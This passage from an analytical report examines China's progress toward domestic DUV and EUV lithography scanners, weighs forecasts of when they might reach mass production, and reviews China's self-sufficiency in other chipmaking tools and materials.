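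| EUV | 13.5 nm | A prototype that makes light but no working chips |

Most of the dry machines come from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a state-backed company founded in 2002. SMEE has done best with i-line machines, which both chipmakers and packaging companies use. Raaijmakers' industry sources consider these machines at least as reliable as those of the American market leader in packaging lithography. SMEE has since moved this business into a separate company, AMIES. SMEE's sales abroad have been small, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* put its share of the global i-line market at 4%.

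In November 2026 SMEE exhibited a model of its newest dry scanner, which comes in i-line and KrF versions. The company claims its machines have helped Chinese fabs produce more than 10 million wafers and are running over 92% of the time, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. If SMEE counts each pass through a scanner, a dozen machines printing 100 wafers an hour could reach 10 million in about a year, so the claim is plausible but doesn't imply a large fleet. SMEE also says its imaging matches that of foreign machines, but its overlay and throughput still lag.

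HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* reports that more than 90% of the key parts in China's new-generation lithography machines are Chinese. If that is right, China is close to independence in the simplest scanners. But Song Zhongping, an analyst quoted in the article, thought it was too early to speak of fully Chinese chipmaking, because the machines on a production line also have to work together.

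Other evidence is less favorable. A Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei in 2025 that a customer's SMEE scanner had been in the fab for a year and still didn't work properly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a government contract that SMEE won in December 2025 for a KrF scanner with 110 nm resolution and 15 nm overlay error. This alignment is accurate enough for coarse layers, but 15 nm is almost the width of the finest wires on SMIC's N+3 process.

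### Three attempts at an immersion scanner

SMEE announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in 2023. A state media outlet reported that SMEE had succeeded, then deleted the report. Tom's Hardware writes that no fab has ever used the machine, while Raaijmakers thinks working units may have gone to SMIC and research institutes. There is no sign that SMIC uses it to make chips for sale.

The second attempt came from companies linked to Huawei. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker that started in 2021 with Huawei's support, develops many kinds of chipmaking equipment and showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025. Its affiliate Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, works on lithography with technical help and staff from SMEE. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng. The newspaper compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, which is more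 than fifteen years old. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by the end of that year.

The third attempt seems to be a merger of the first two. On 27 July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The next day Reuters identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has no website and had never announced a product.

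Reuters got the name Aishengna from a single unnamed source, who said the company had taken in teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Corporate records give this some support, since Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address. Raaijmakers thought it very unlikely that an unknown company could suddenly produce a usable immersion scanner, and suspected that SMEE was the real manufacturer. But if Reuters' source is right, Aishengna is made up mostly of engineers who have worked on the problem for years. SMEE's record is a stronger reason for doubt, since it struggled even with dry 248 nm and 193 nm machines, and immersion is harder.

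The news cut ASML's market value by more than €60 billion within two days. ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025 (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*), so Aishengna's planned output for 2027 would be about 15% of that.

It is unclear whether the first machines have arrived. Reuters described the deliveries as still to come. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five systems and that validation had begun. Five was the company's planned output for the whole year, so either it was well ahead of its plan or DIGITIMES counted some of the earlier test machines. No further deliveries are publicly known.

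### What nobody outside the project knows

Throughput is the most important missing number. Raaijmakers guesses that a Chinese immersion scanner would print only a handful of wafers an hour. He puts the minimum for a commercial machine at around 100, and ASML's best models print well over 300. He bases his guess on the general difficulty of immersion rather than on any measurement, but no better figure is public.

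A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. At three exposures for each of its dozen critical layers, a 7 nm wafer would pass through an immersion scanner 36 times. If the scanner runs 80% of the time, then:

| Wafers printed per hour | Finished 7 nm wafers a month, one scanner | Finished 7 nm wafers a month, 20 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| 330 (ASML's best) | 5,280 | 105,600 |

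If Raaijmakers is right, 20 Aishengna scanners would add very little to China's present 7 nm capacity of roughly 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. At 100 wafers an hour, they could raise that capacity by half or more, provided they are also accurate enough for 7 nm. The number of machines alone is therefore weak evidence of how much capacity they would add.

Aishengna's machine may have a low throughput because it may have only one stage. Kim Hyung-jun, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, said in The Korea Herald's *China's homegrown DUV jolts chip industry, but yield test looms* that he understands it to have a single stage, though nobody has confirmed this. ASML's scanners have two, so they can measure one wafer while they expose another. SMEE advertises dual stages for its latest dry scanner, so Aishengna could probably adopt the design later if its first machines lack it.

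Overlay is also unknown. If the machine matched the NXT:1950i, its overlay error would be about 3 nm, which might be enough for 28 nm chips but would leave little margin for quadruple patterning. Its layers would also have to line up with those printed by the ASML machines that Chinese fabs already own. Raaijmakers says this takes years of calibration and software work, and that it is one reason Nikon never took much of the market from ASML with cheaper machines that were at least as capable. A fab could avoid part of the problem by using the Chinese machines for coarser layers at first and keeping its ASML scanners for the finest.

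Tom's Hardware reports that many of the machines' critical components still come from Japan, and that delays in supplying them limit production to about five machines in 2026. Japan could presumably stop these exports, as it already controls others. An Aishengna scanner with Japanese parts would protect a Chinese fab from a Dutch ban but would not yet pass the test of expansion.

There is no public evidence that the machines print chips for sale. The first ones are for validation, which takes time even with a good scanner. Shim Dae-yong, a former vice president of SK Hynix, said that his company needed two to three years to get meaningful yields from ASML's immersion machines. He expects a Chinese machine to start with yields of 10–20% on advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers seem willing to accept low yields at first. Nikkei learned that SMIC and CXMT had both lost a lot of yield when using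 domestic equipment but continued their trials. An engineer at Naura, a large Chinese toolmaker, said that chipmakers also give domestic suppliers the settings and data from their foreign machines. In a fab full of ASML scanners, Aishengna would have very good reference data for improving its own scanner.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The best account of China's EUV project is a Reuters investigation from December 2025, republished by Daily Sabah as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine produces EUV light but, as of the report, had not made working chips. It nearly fills a factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a bus. The team made the prototype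 much larger to get more power after trying and failing to match ASML's size.

Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which work in considerable secrecy. One former ASML engineer received an identity card in a false name and found old colleagues also working under aliases. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk.

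Many of the prototype's parts are foreign. The project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, according to one of the two people and another source. This is a sensible way to build one machine and learn how it works, but the supply of salvaged parts is limited. To build EUV scanners in quantity, China would need its own version of nearly every part.

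Reuters' sources say the prototype lags mainly because the researchers have struggled to obtain optical systems like those from Zeiss. An institute in Changchun made the machine operational by finding a way to feed EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

It is not entirely clear how far the machine has progressed. Reuters wrote only that it had not produced working chips, so it might have printed test patterns, but Tom's Hardware writes that it has not yet exposed a wafer. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and no independent expert has described the machine publicly. But the sources volunteered its main weaknesses, which makes their account more believable than a press release.

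### The 15-watt light source

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a company founded in 2024 by graduates of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed an EUV light source at an industry fair in Shanghai. The device produces light much as ASML's does, by hitting metal droplets with a laser. Langdao claims an output of more than 15 watts, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% domestic components. It did not switch the source on at the fair, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that all the figures come from the company.

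The photoresist needs a certain amount of light before it reacts, so each exposure takes longer with a less powerful light source. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, and ASML's now exceed 600, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. A scanner with a 15-watt source would need 33 times as long for each exposure as one with a 500-watt source.

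The real gap is probably larger. ASML measures EUV power at the intermediate focus, where a large mirror concentrates the light before it enters the scanner. Langdao has not shown such a mirror and seems to have measured at the plasma, where the light still spreads in all directions. Much of that light would never reach the focus. The source converts only a little over 2% of the laser's power into EUV light. At that rate, producing 500 watts at the plasma would take a laser of about 25 kilowatts, compared with the prototype's 1-kilowatt laser.

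ASML's early test machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and its commercial machines reached 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. Langdao's 15 watts would be close to the power of ASML's earliest sources even if both companies had measured in the same place. Langdao says it has shown that a stronger version works in principle, but it has not published that version's power. The company hopes to commercialise its technology in three to five years.

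The 90% figure is hard to interpret. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* points out that Langdao has not explained whether the figure refers to the number of components, their value or something else. If it refers to the number of components, the missing 10% could include the most difficult ones.

Some experts see politics behind such announcements. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggests that China wants to convince Washington that US export controls are pointless. Kim adds that state-funded projects have to show results. CSIS likewise argues that local governments and companies exaggerate to win recognition and money from Beijing. These are good reasons to discount Langdao's claims, but they apply much less to the Shenzhen prototype, which the government tried to keep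 secret.

### Other ways to make EUV light

Two other Chinese groups have published better figures than Langdao's, according to Tom's Hardware. Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, leads a team that uses a solid-state laser instead of ASML's carbon dioxide laser. The team's source converts 3.42% of the laser's power into EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5%. Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses a laser to vaporise the fuel and then heats the vapour with an electric discharge. The group's source has reached around 100 watts. Some of ASML's early test machines also used discharge sources before the company settled on lasers.

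Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce light without plasma. Their method, steady-state microbunching (SSMB), uses a particle accelerator in which electrons circulate at nearly the speed of light. Electrons give off light when magnets bend their path. Normally they emit it at random, so the waves partly cancel out and the total power grows only in proportion to the number of electrons, N. SSMB uses a laser to squeeze the electrons into bunches much shorter than the wavelength of the light they should emit. The waves from each bunch then add up in step and the power grows with N², so a million electrons give off a million times as much light as they would out of step.

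A steady-state microbunching (SSMB) ring could in principle produce a strong, steady beam without the tin debris that dirties mirrors in a plasma source. But the ring would be 100 to 150 metres around, so a chipmaker would have to design its fab around it. Tom's Hardware describes SSMB as an academic project, and there is no sign that a chipmaker is about to use it.

A machine from Hangzhou draws circuits directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons instead of light. Local officials claim it can draw lines as fine as 8 nm. CSIS explains that it can't replace EUV because the beam has to draw the pattern point by point, while a scanner projects a whole pattern at once. The machine is useful for research and for making masks, but it is far too slow to make AI chips in large numbers.

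### From a light source to a scanner

Even with a strong light source, China would still have to build most of the EUV scanner. The light bounces off about ten mirrors before it reaches the wafer, and even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that hits it, so roughly 3% (0.7¹⁰) is left at the end. If the mirrors reflected 60% instead, only 0.6% would be left, and the scanner would need a source nearly five times as powerful to print at the same speed. China's weakness in optics therefore makes its weakness in light sources worse. The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth, because unevenness scatters light and blurs the pattern.

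EUV also requires special masks, photoresists and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the mask. Inside the machine, engineers have to control stray particles and the hydrogen that protects the mirrors. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn says that making all of this work together takes decades of experience. He points out that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never managed to bring an EUV machine to market.

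Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, is more optimistic. He told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine is "technically feasible" and that the only question is when. Unlike ASML in its early years, Chinese engineers know that EUV works and roughly how. Ahn accepts that China could demonstrate an EUV machine once, so the two mostly disagree about how much of ASML's long development China can skip. Knowing which design works saves the time ASML spent on alternatives, but much less of the time needed to polish mirrors or track down defects. Chinese engineers have yet to finish that work even for immersion DUV.

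## When could Chinese lithography reach mass production?

Chinese immersion scanners will probably mass-produce 7 nm chips by the early or mid-2030s. Chinese EUV scanners are unlikely to mass-produce 5 nm chips before the late 2030s. The most detailed public case for such dates is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and The Substrate. Others have named dates as early as 2028, but most were predicting easier milestones.

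The AI Futures Project asked when Chinese DUV scanners capable of 7 nm production would enter large-scale commercial use, and when Chinese EUV scanners capable of 5 nm production would. A machine that makes a few working chips in a laboratory would not count, because it would add almost nothing to the supply of AI chips.

### How ASML's history becomes a forecast

The calculation is a single addition:

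Chinese date = Chinese starting point + years the US-led chain needed from a comparable point

It is hard to find the point in the industry's history that is comparable to China's progress, and the AI Futures Project tried two methods. The first takes the time the industry needed to go from the beginning of development to commercial production and adds it to the year China began. The second finds the ASML machine that most resembles the best Chinese machine and counts how long ASML and its customers needed to reach commercial production from there. For each method, the group chose an early and a late version of the dates and used the midpoint as its median.

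| Method | Interval in the US-led chain | Years | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry history (early) | First DUV research tool, 1988, to TSMC's 7 nm production, 2018 | 30 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry history (late) | ASML's first KrF scanner, 1991, to TSMC's 7 nm production, 2018 | 27 | SMEE's first KrF scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, matching machines (early) | ASML's machines of 2007 to its NXT:1980Di, 2015 | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
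| DUV, matching machines (late) | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production, 2018 | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry history (early) | US research consortium, 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm production, 2020 | 23 | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry history (late) | US research consortium, 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm production, 2020 | 23 | Huawei's turn to chipmaking tools, 2021 | 2044 |
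| EUV, matching machines (early) | ASML's demonstration tools of 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm production, 2020 | 12 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, matching machines (late) | ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm production, 2020 | 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The midpoint estimates for mass production with Chinese DUV lithography are 2035 based on industry history and 2034–35 based on matching machines. For EUV, they are 2041 and 2038. The two methods agree well, but they are not independent, because both take ASML and TSMC as the model and three of the four DUV calculations end with the same event, TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018.

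### Testing the starting points

Some of the starting points are hard to defend. The earliest DUV date, 2032, is based on comparing SMEE at its founding in 2002 with Nikon in 1988, when Nikon already had a finished machine. Comparing founding dates would be fairer. ASML was founded in 1984, 34 years before TSMC's 7 nm production, and the same interval would take SMEE to 2036. Even that is generous because, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, ASML inherited a lithography project from its parent company Philips, while SMEE started almost from nothing.

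The latest EUV date, 2044, is too late. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration tools in 2006, nine years after the American consortium began. At that speed, a serious Chinese effort that started in 2021 would have produced a comparable machine around 2030. The Shenzhen team finished its prototype in early 2025, so the work either began before 2021 or went faster than ASML's. However, the prototype contains many ASML parts, so the remaining work may go more slowly.

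Matching machines avoids these problems by starting from what China has now, but the result depends heavily on the match. The AI Futures Project considered Yuliangsheng's prototype similar to ASML's immersion scanners of 2007. By that year, ASML could report that its immersion systems had processed more than four million wafers. Yuliangsheng had a few machines in testing. In terms of experience, 2004 would be a better match, because ASML shipped its first immersion scanner then. The Financial Times, on the other hand, compared the Chinese machine to the NXT:1950i, which ASML first shipped in 2009. Each choice gives a different forecast:

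| ASML year matched to China's 2025 prototype | Chinese equivalent of the NXT:1980Di | Large-scale 7 nm production |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2036 | 2039 |
| 2007 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 2009 | 2031 | 2034 |

The range of 2033 to 2036 is therefore too narrow. A range of about 2031 to 2039 would better reflect how little anyone knows about the machine, but it still assumes that China moves at ASML's pace.

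### Would a follower be faster?

China can avoid many of the mistakes that others made. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it turned to tin. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes much larger detours. In 1997, an industry task force ranked EUV only fourth among the candidates to succeed DUV. Canon bet on X-rays and Nikon on electron beams, and ASML had its own electron-beam venture until 2001.

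But most of these detours were over by 2006, so skipping them saves little of the 12 to 14 years that the EUV forecast adds by matching machines. China still has to solve the problems that remained then, such as making a powerful, long-lasting light source, defect-free masks and durable mirrors.

ASML also lost time for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Global chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001, and companies had less to spend on research. Meanwhile, DUV kept improving, which made EUV less urgent. China's effort has state funding and is much more urgent because its chipmakers can't buy an EUV machine from anyone.

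The case for a faster schedule is stronger for DUV. Before TSMC could start 7 nm production in 2018, it had to develop several generations of transistors and wiring, in addition to having good enough scanners. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML scanners, so a Chinese scanner would go into a fab where the rest of the process works. China might therefore need considerably less than the 8 to 11 years in the forecast.

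China has so far moved through the DUV generations no faster than ASML did. ASML took 13 years to get from its first KrF scanner to its first immersion scanner. SMEE sold its first KrF scanner in 2011, and SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner 14 years later, in 2025. But for much of that time Chinese fabs could buy ASML's machines, and few wanted SMEE's. Yuliangsheng, which started in 2022, had a prototype within about three years, though with SMEE's help.

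The method also leaves out the companies that failed. ASML, Nikon and Canon all promised their customers production-ready EUV machines by 2009. Canon had given up by that year, and Nikon followed in 2011. ASML shipped its first production system in 2013, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale until 2019. ASML's history can help estimate when China will mass-produce chips with EUV if it succeeds, but not how likely it is to succeed. Nikon had decades of experience with scanners and still failed, so there is a real chance that China will not be mass-producing chips with EUV even by 2044. The risk of failure is smaller for immersion DUV scanners, which both ASML and Nikon built.

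### Did the July reports overturn the forecast?

About a month after the forecast appeared, The Information and Reuters reported that Aishengna had begun making immersion scanners. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented this as an embarrassment for the forecasters. The AI Futures Project never wrote "at the earliest"; its DUV ranges begin in 2032 and 2033, and the mid-2030s are its central estimate. The news was also about making scanners, while the forecast is about using them to make 7 nm chips on a large scale.

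The forecasters had already accounted for Yuliangsheng's goal of mass production in 2027, and they expected the resulting machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i from 2009. If China's 2025 prototype corresponds to ASML's position in 2007, a production machine in 2027 would match ASML's two-year pace. After the NXT:1950i, ASML took another six years to ship the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC took nine to start 7 nm production.

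JP Morgan analysts made a similar point in a note quoted by The Straits Times, saying that a handful of machines is very different from machines that maintain their yield, overlay and throughput over thousands of wafer runs. An unnamed industry expert was harsher in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*. The expert said that SMEE has been promising a 28 nm scanner "in half a year" for about a decade, and that the news is more about publicity and long-term prospects than independence.

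The reports are still mildly good news for China. The AI Futures Project had worried that China might be spreading its resources over too many competing projects, and Aishengna has reportedly combined two of the main teams. Three large chipmakers also seem willing to take its machines. If the 2027 machines prove fast, accurate and reliable, China would not need very many, so large-scale use could follow within a few years. These developments make the earlier dates in the DUV range somewhat more likely, but nobody has published the measurements that would justify a bigger change.

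### What other forecasters count as success

UBS seems much more optimistic about Chinese DUV than the AI Futures Project. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank's analysts expect high-volume production of immersion systems between 2028 and 2031. However, Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术* describes this as a prediction that China will be able to manufacture the scanners on a large scale, which could happen years before it uses them to make advanced chips. ASML's immersion scanners had processed millions of wafers by 2007, but TSMC did not start 7 nm production until 2018. The UBS and AI Futures Project forecasts could therefore both be right.

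UBS and the AI Futures Project largely agree on EUV. UBS does not expect a viable Chinese alternative within a decade. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, analysts led by Francois-Xavier Bouvignies looked at patents for light sources and lasers and concluded that China is roughly where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, which matches one of the AI Futures Project's midpoints. This is weak confirmation, because both forecasts rely on ASML's history. Patents for light sources are also not evidence of progress in optics, which seem to be the Shenzhen prototype's biggest weakness.

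Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in March 2026 that China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV by 2030. He thought it might then make on the order of 100 DUV tools a year, though he called this a shot in the dark. Production would have to grow by about 70% a year to reach that level from 20 machines in 2027. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion systems in 2026, plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028. Both increases would bring its annual capacity to about 220 systems.

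Patel's prediction is stricter than the AI Futures Project's because "fully domestic" rules out the lenses, optics and stages that China still buys from Japan, while the AI Futures Project does not require every part to be Chinese. But it is also looser, because Patel spoke of DUV in general, which includes the dry scanners that SMEE says it already makes mostly from Chinese parts. If those count, his prediction may come true even if China has no good immersion scanner. If he meant immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips in volume, he disagrees with the AI Futures Project, and China would have to do in five years what took ASML and its customers 8 to 11.

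Patel is more cautious about EUV. He expects China to have working machines by 2030 but not to make many of them, and he notes that ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production. On that schedule, China would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, at or slightly before the earliest EUV date in the AI Futures forecast.

The Chinese government's 2028 target only requires the EUV prototype to make working chips, which is an earlier step than mass production. Researchers made the first test chips with an ASML EUV machine in 2008, and TSMC started 5 nm production 12 years later. If China met its target and then kept to ASML's pace, it would reach the same point in 2040.

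For DUV, the best guide is a proposal that Chinese industry leaders published in February 2026. TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026) reports that they include SMIC's co-founder and the leaders of the toolmaker Naura and the software company Empyrean. They describe the country's chip industry as "small, fragmented and weak" and call for a national effort to build a Chinese ASML by 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, they want stable production on a domestic 14 nm line and a trial run of a fully domestic 7 nm line by then. They are seeking public money for an ambitious plan, so they have little reason to aim low, yet they propose only a trial at 7 nm for 2030. Large-scale production would follow in the early 2030s at best.

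ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview cited in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. This often-quoted figure is harder to turn into a date. If it means that China will reach each milestone 10 to 15 years after others did, China should reach TSMC's 5 nm milestone between 2030 and 2035. If it means that China needed another 10 to 15 years from 2024, when Fouquet made the remark, the date is between 2034 and 2039.

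A Metaculus question on when China will manufacture EUV equipment depends on what counts as a "fully functional EUV lithography machine". A single prototype might qualify before 2030, years before any fab could use such machines in production. In 2021 the Georgetown research centre CSET asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, which could take longer than independence or never happen. UBS doubts that anyone outside China will use Chinese scanners, but China could still equip all its own fabs with them.

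| Forecast or target | What has to happen | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production of 7 nm chips (DUV) or 5 nm chips (EUV) | 2032–2038 | 2037–2044 |
| UBS | Volume manufacturing of immersion scanners; a viable alternative to ASML's EUV | 2028–2031 | After 2036 |
| Patel | Fully domestic DUV; EUV machines that work but are few in number | By 2030 | By 2030 |
| Chinese government | Working chips from the EUV prototype | – | 2028 |
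| Chinese industry leaders | Trial run of a fully domestic 7 nm line | By 2030 | – |

These forecasts seem to disagree mostly because they refer to different milestones. None implies that China will mass-produce chips with EUV before about 2035. They do differ, by perhaps five years, on how quickly a Chinese immersion scanner can go from the first production models to 7 nm work.

### People, secrets and spare parts

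Hiring from ASML has probably helped China more than anything else. The experts in CSET's survey rated people with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines to inspect combined. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), one prominent China watcher suggested that the Dutch authorities had allowed a "massive security failure".

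SMIC provides a precedent for gaining expertise by hiring from competitors. Its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and the AI Futures Project credits him and the engineers he brought with him for making SMIC a global player. ASML can limit who works on EUV, but privacy laws make it hard to keep track of former employees, and it can do little to enforce a contract once someone is in China. However, the supply of former ASML employees is limited, and their knowledge goes out of date as ASML's machines improve.

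Stolen designs are probably less useful than recruited staff. Hackers from China have broken into ASML several times, and a former employee took trade secrets to China, though ASML thought the employee's theft was unlikely to be material to its business. A drawing can show a mirror's shape and required smoothness, but not how to polish it. Stolen files are most useful to people who already know the machine, so theft and recruitment make each other more useful.

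Chinese engineers can also learn by taking apart some of the about 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. With salvaged parts, a team can work on the light source, for example, before a Chinese company can make a suitable mirror. Being able to work on different components at the same time may be the greatest benefit of foreign parts. But ASML forbids its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else, so a production line would need Chinese replacements.

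Those replacements will have to come from suppliers with much less experience than ASML's. Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers were world leaders before they worked on EUV, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university research. Every component of a scanner has to be good enough, so one slow supplier can delay the whole machine, as reportedly happened to Aishengna in 2026. State funding and AI-assisted engineering may shorten such delays, but engineers would still have to make and test the parts.

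### Why scanners have to improve inside fabs

A scanner improves mainly through use. Many faults are rare, and engineers can only find them by printing large numbers of wafers. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 wafers. On a scanner that prints 330 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, it will appear about every day and a half. On one that runs as often but prints only five an hour, as Raaijmakers guessed for the Chinese machines, it will take more than three months to appear. Engineers have to wait again after each attempted repair to see whether it worked, so a slow scanner takes longer to improve.

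Finding the cause of a defect is just as hard. The scanner, the photoresist, the etching tool or a mask can cause a broken wire, and the scanner's maker can't tell which without the fab's measurements and people who know the other steps. TSMC's head of EUV described his company and ASML as "one team". ASML's customers also paid for much of the work. In 2012 Intel committed $4 billion to ASML, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each, according to VerWey.

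Chinese scanner makers have weaker partners. SMIC has less experience at the leading edge than TSMC and much less revenue ($8 billion in 2024, compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025). Its low yields at 7 nm make it harder to tell whether a new scanner or the existing process is causing defects. Testing on an advanced line also takes up time that SMIC could use to make chips for Huawei.

Chinese fabs have avoided domestic scanners because ASML machines give them more wafers and better yields. A manager who has an ASML machine gains nothing by switching. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that academics had checked the domestic machines but that no chipmaker had ever dared to turn one on in its fab. The domestic machines won't improve without use in production, and fabs are waiting for better machines before they switch.

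If SMEE's claims about its dry scanners are true, major Chinese fabs now trust them with simpler layers. SMIC's tests of the Yuliangsheng scanner matter more for AI chips, but it is unclear how many wafers SMIC has run or for which layers. The AI Futures Project considers the use of Chinese scanners in real production one of the most valuable signs to watch, and much more valuable than any toolmaker's announcement.

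Beijing could order fabs to use Chinese scanners. Its current rule requires half of the equipment for new capacity to be Chinese. This puts little pressure on fabs to adopt Chinese scanners, because they can meet the requirement with etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still do all their lithography on ASML machines.

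## Which other tools, materials and software still come from abroad?

Chinese toolmakers can supply much of the equipment for a 28 nm fab. For more advanced chips, Chinese fabs still depend on foreign companies for several types of tool besides scanners, for materials such as photoresist, and for many of the parts inside Chinese tools.

Most of the shares in the table come from *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), research by the brokerage Bernstein. They are shares of what fabs in China spend on each type of tool.

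| Category | Leading Chinese firms | Chinese share of sales in China | Most advanced use reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Naura, AMEC | 31% (2025) | Trial on SMIC's 7 nm line (December 2025) |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | 27% (2025) | Flash memory at YMTC (January 2026) |
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | Naura, ACM Research | About 50% (December 2025) | Order for Hua Hong's 28 nm lines (January 2026) |
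| Ion implantation | Naura and others | 13% (2025) | – |
| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse, Wuhan Jingce | 10% (2025) | – |
| Design software | Empyrean | At most about 20% (2026) | – |
| Silicon wafers | – | – | Likely bottleneck for advanced chips (August 2025) |
| Photoresist | – | – | Likely bottleneck for advanced chips (August 2025) |
| Precision parts for tools | – | – | Imported parts limit output of Chinese scanners (July 2026) |

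The cleaning figure comes from analysts cited in the Reuters report that SoylentNews reproduced. The design software figure is what remains after subtracting the shares of the three big foreign suppliers. A dash means that data is missing, so China may still make products in that category.

AMEC may have gone further in etching than the table shows, but reports from January 2026 conflict with each other. According to CNews' *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026), AMEC's 5 nm etcher has passed TSMC's tests. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn* describes the same machine as still in validation. Both rely on Chinese media. AMEC had already supplied TSMC's 5 nm lines with etchers for coarser features, so the machine may have qualified for some steps and still be on trial for others.

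China's semiconductor industry association puts the domestic share of inspection tools at 25%, while Bernstein puts it at 10%. Chinese companies may be selling many simple measuring machines but few expensive ones, which could explain the difference.

Chinese toolmakers probably make almost all of these sales in China. Bernstein estimates that China bought about two fifths of the world's wafer-making equipment in 2025. If Chinese toolmakers sold nothing abroad, their shares of the Chinese market would give them about 13% of the world market in etching and 11% in deposition. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts the actual figures slightly lower, at 10.2% for etching and cleaning together and 9.8% for deposition.

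### Why etching moved faster than inspection

Until 2022, Chinese fabs treated domestic tools as backups, because they could learn an advanced process faster with foreign machines. Bernstein's analysts call the US controls of October 2022 the tipping point. Fabs that could no longer count on foreign tools for advanced chips had to help Chinese suppliers improve. They gave suppliers access to processes they had kept closed and let them run prototypes on production lines.

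This helped every kind of toolmaker, but etching had other advantages, including a large market. CSET put worldwide sales of dry etching tools at about $18.5 billion in 2024. Multipatterning adds etching and deposition steps, so Chinese fabs need even more of these tools per wafer. Etching steps also vary in difficulty, so a new supplier can begin with coarse features, where a small error does little harm, and work towards the finest ones. Cleaning is also easier for new suppliers to enter, because the machine doesn't have to create a pattern.

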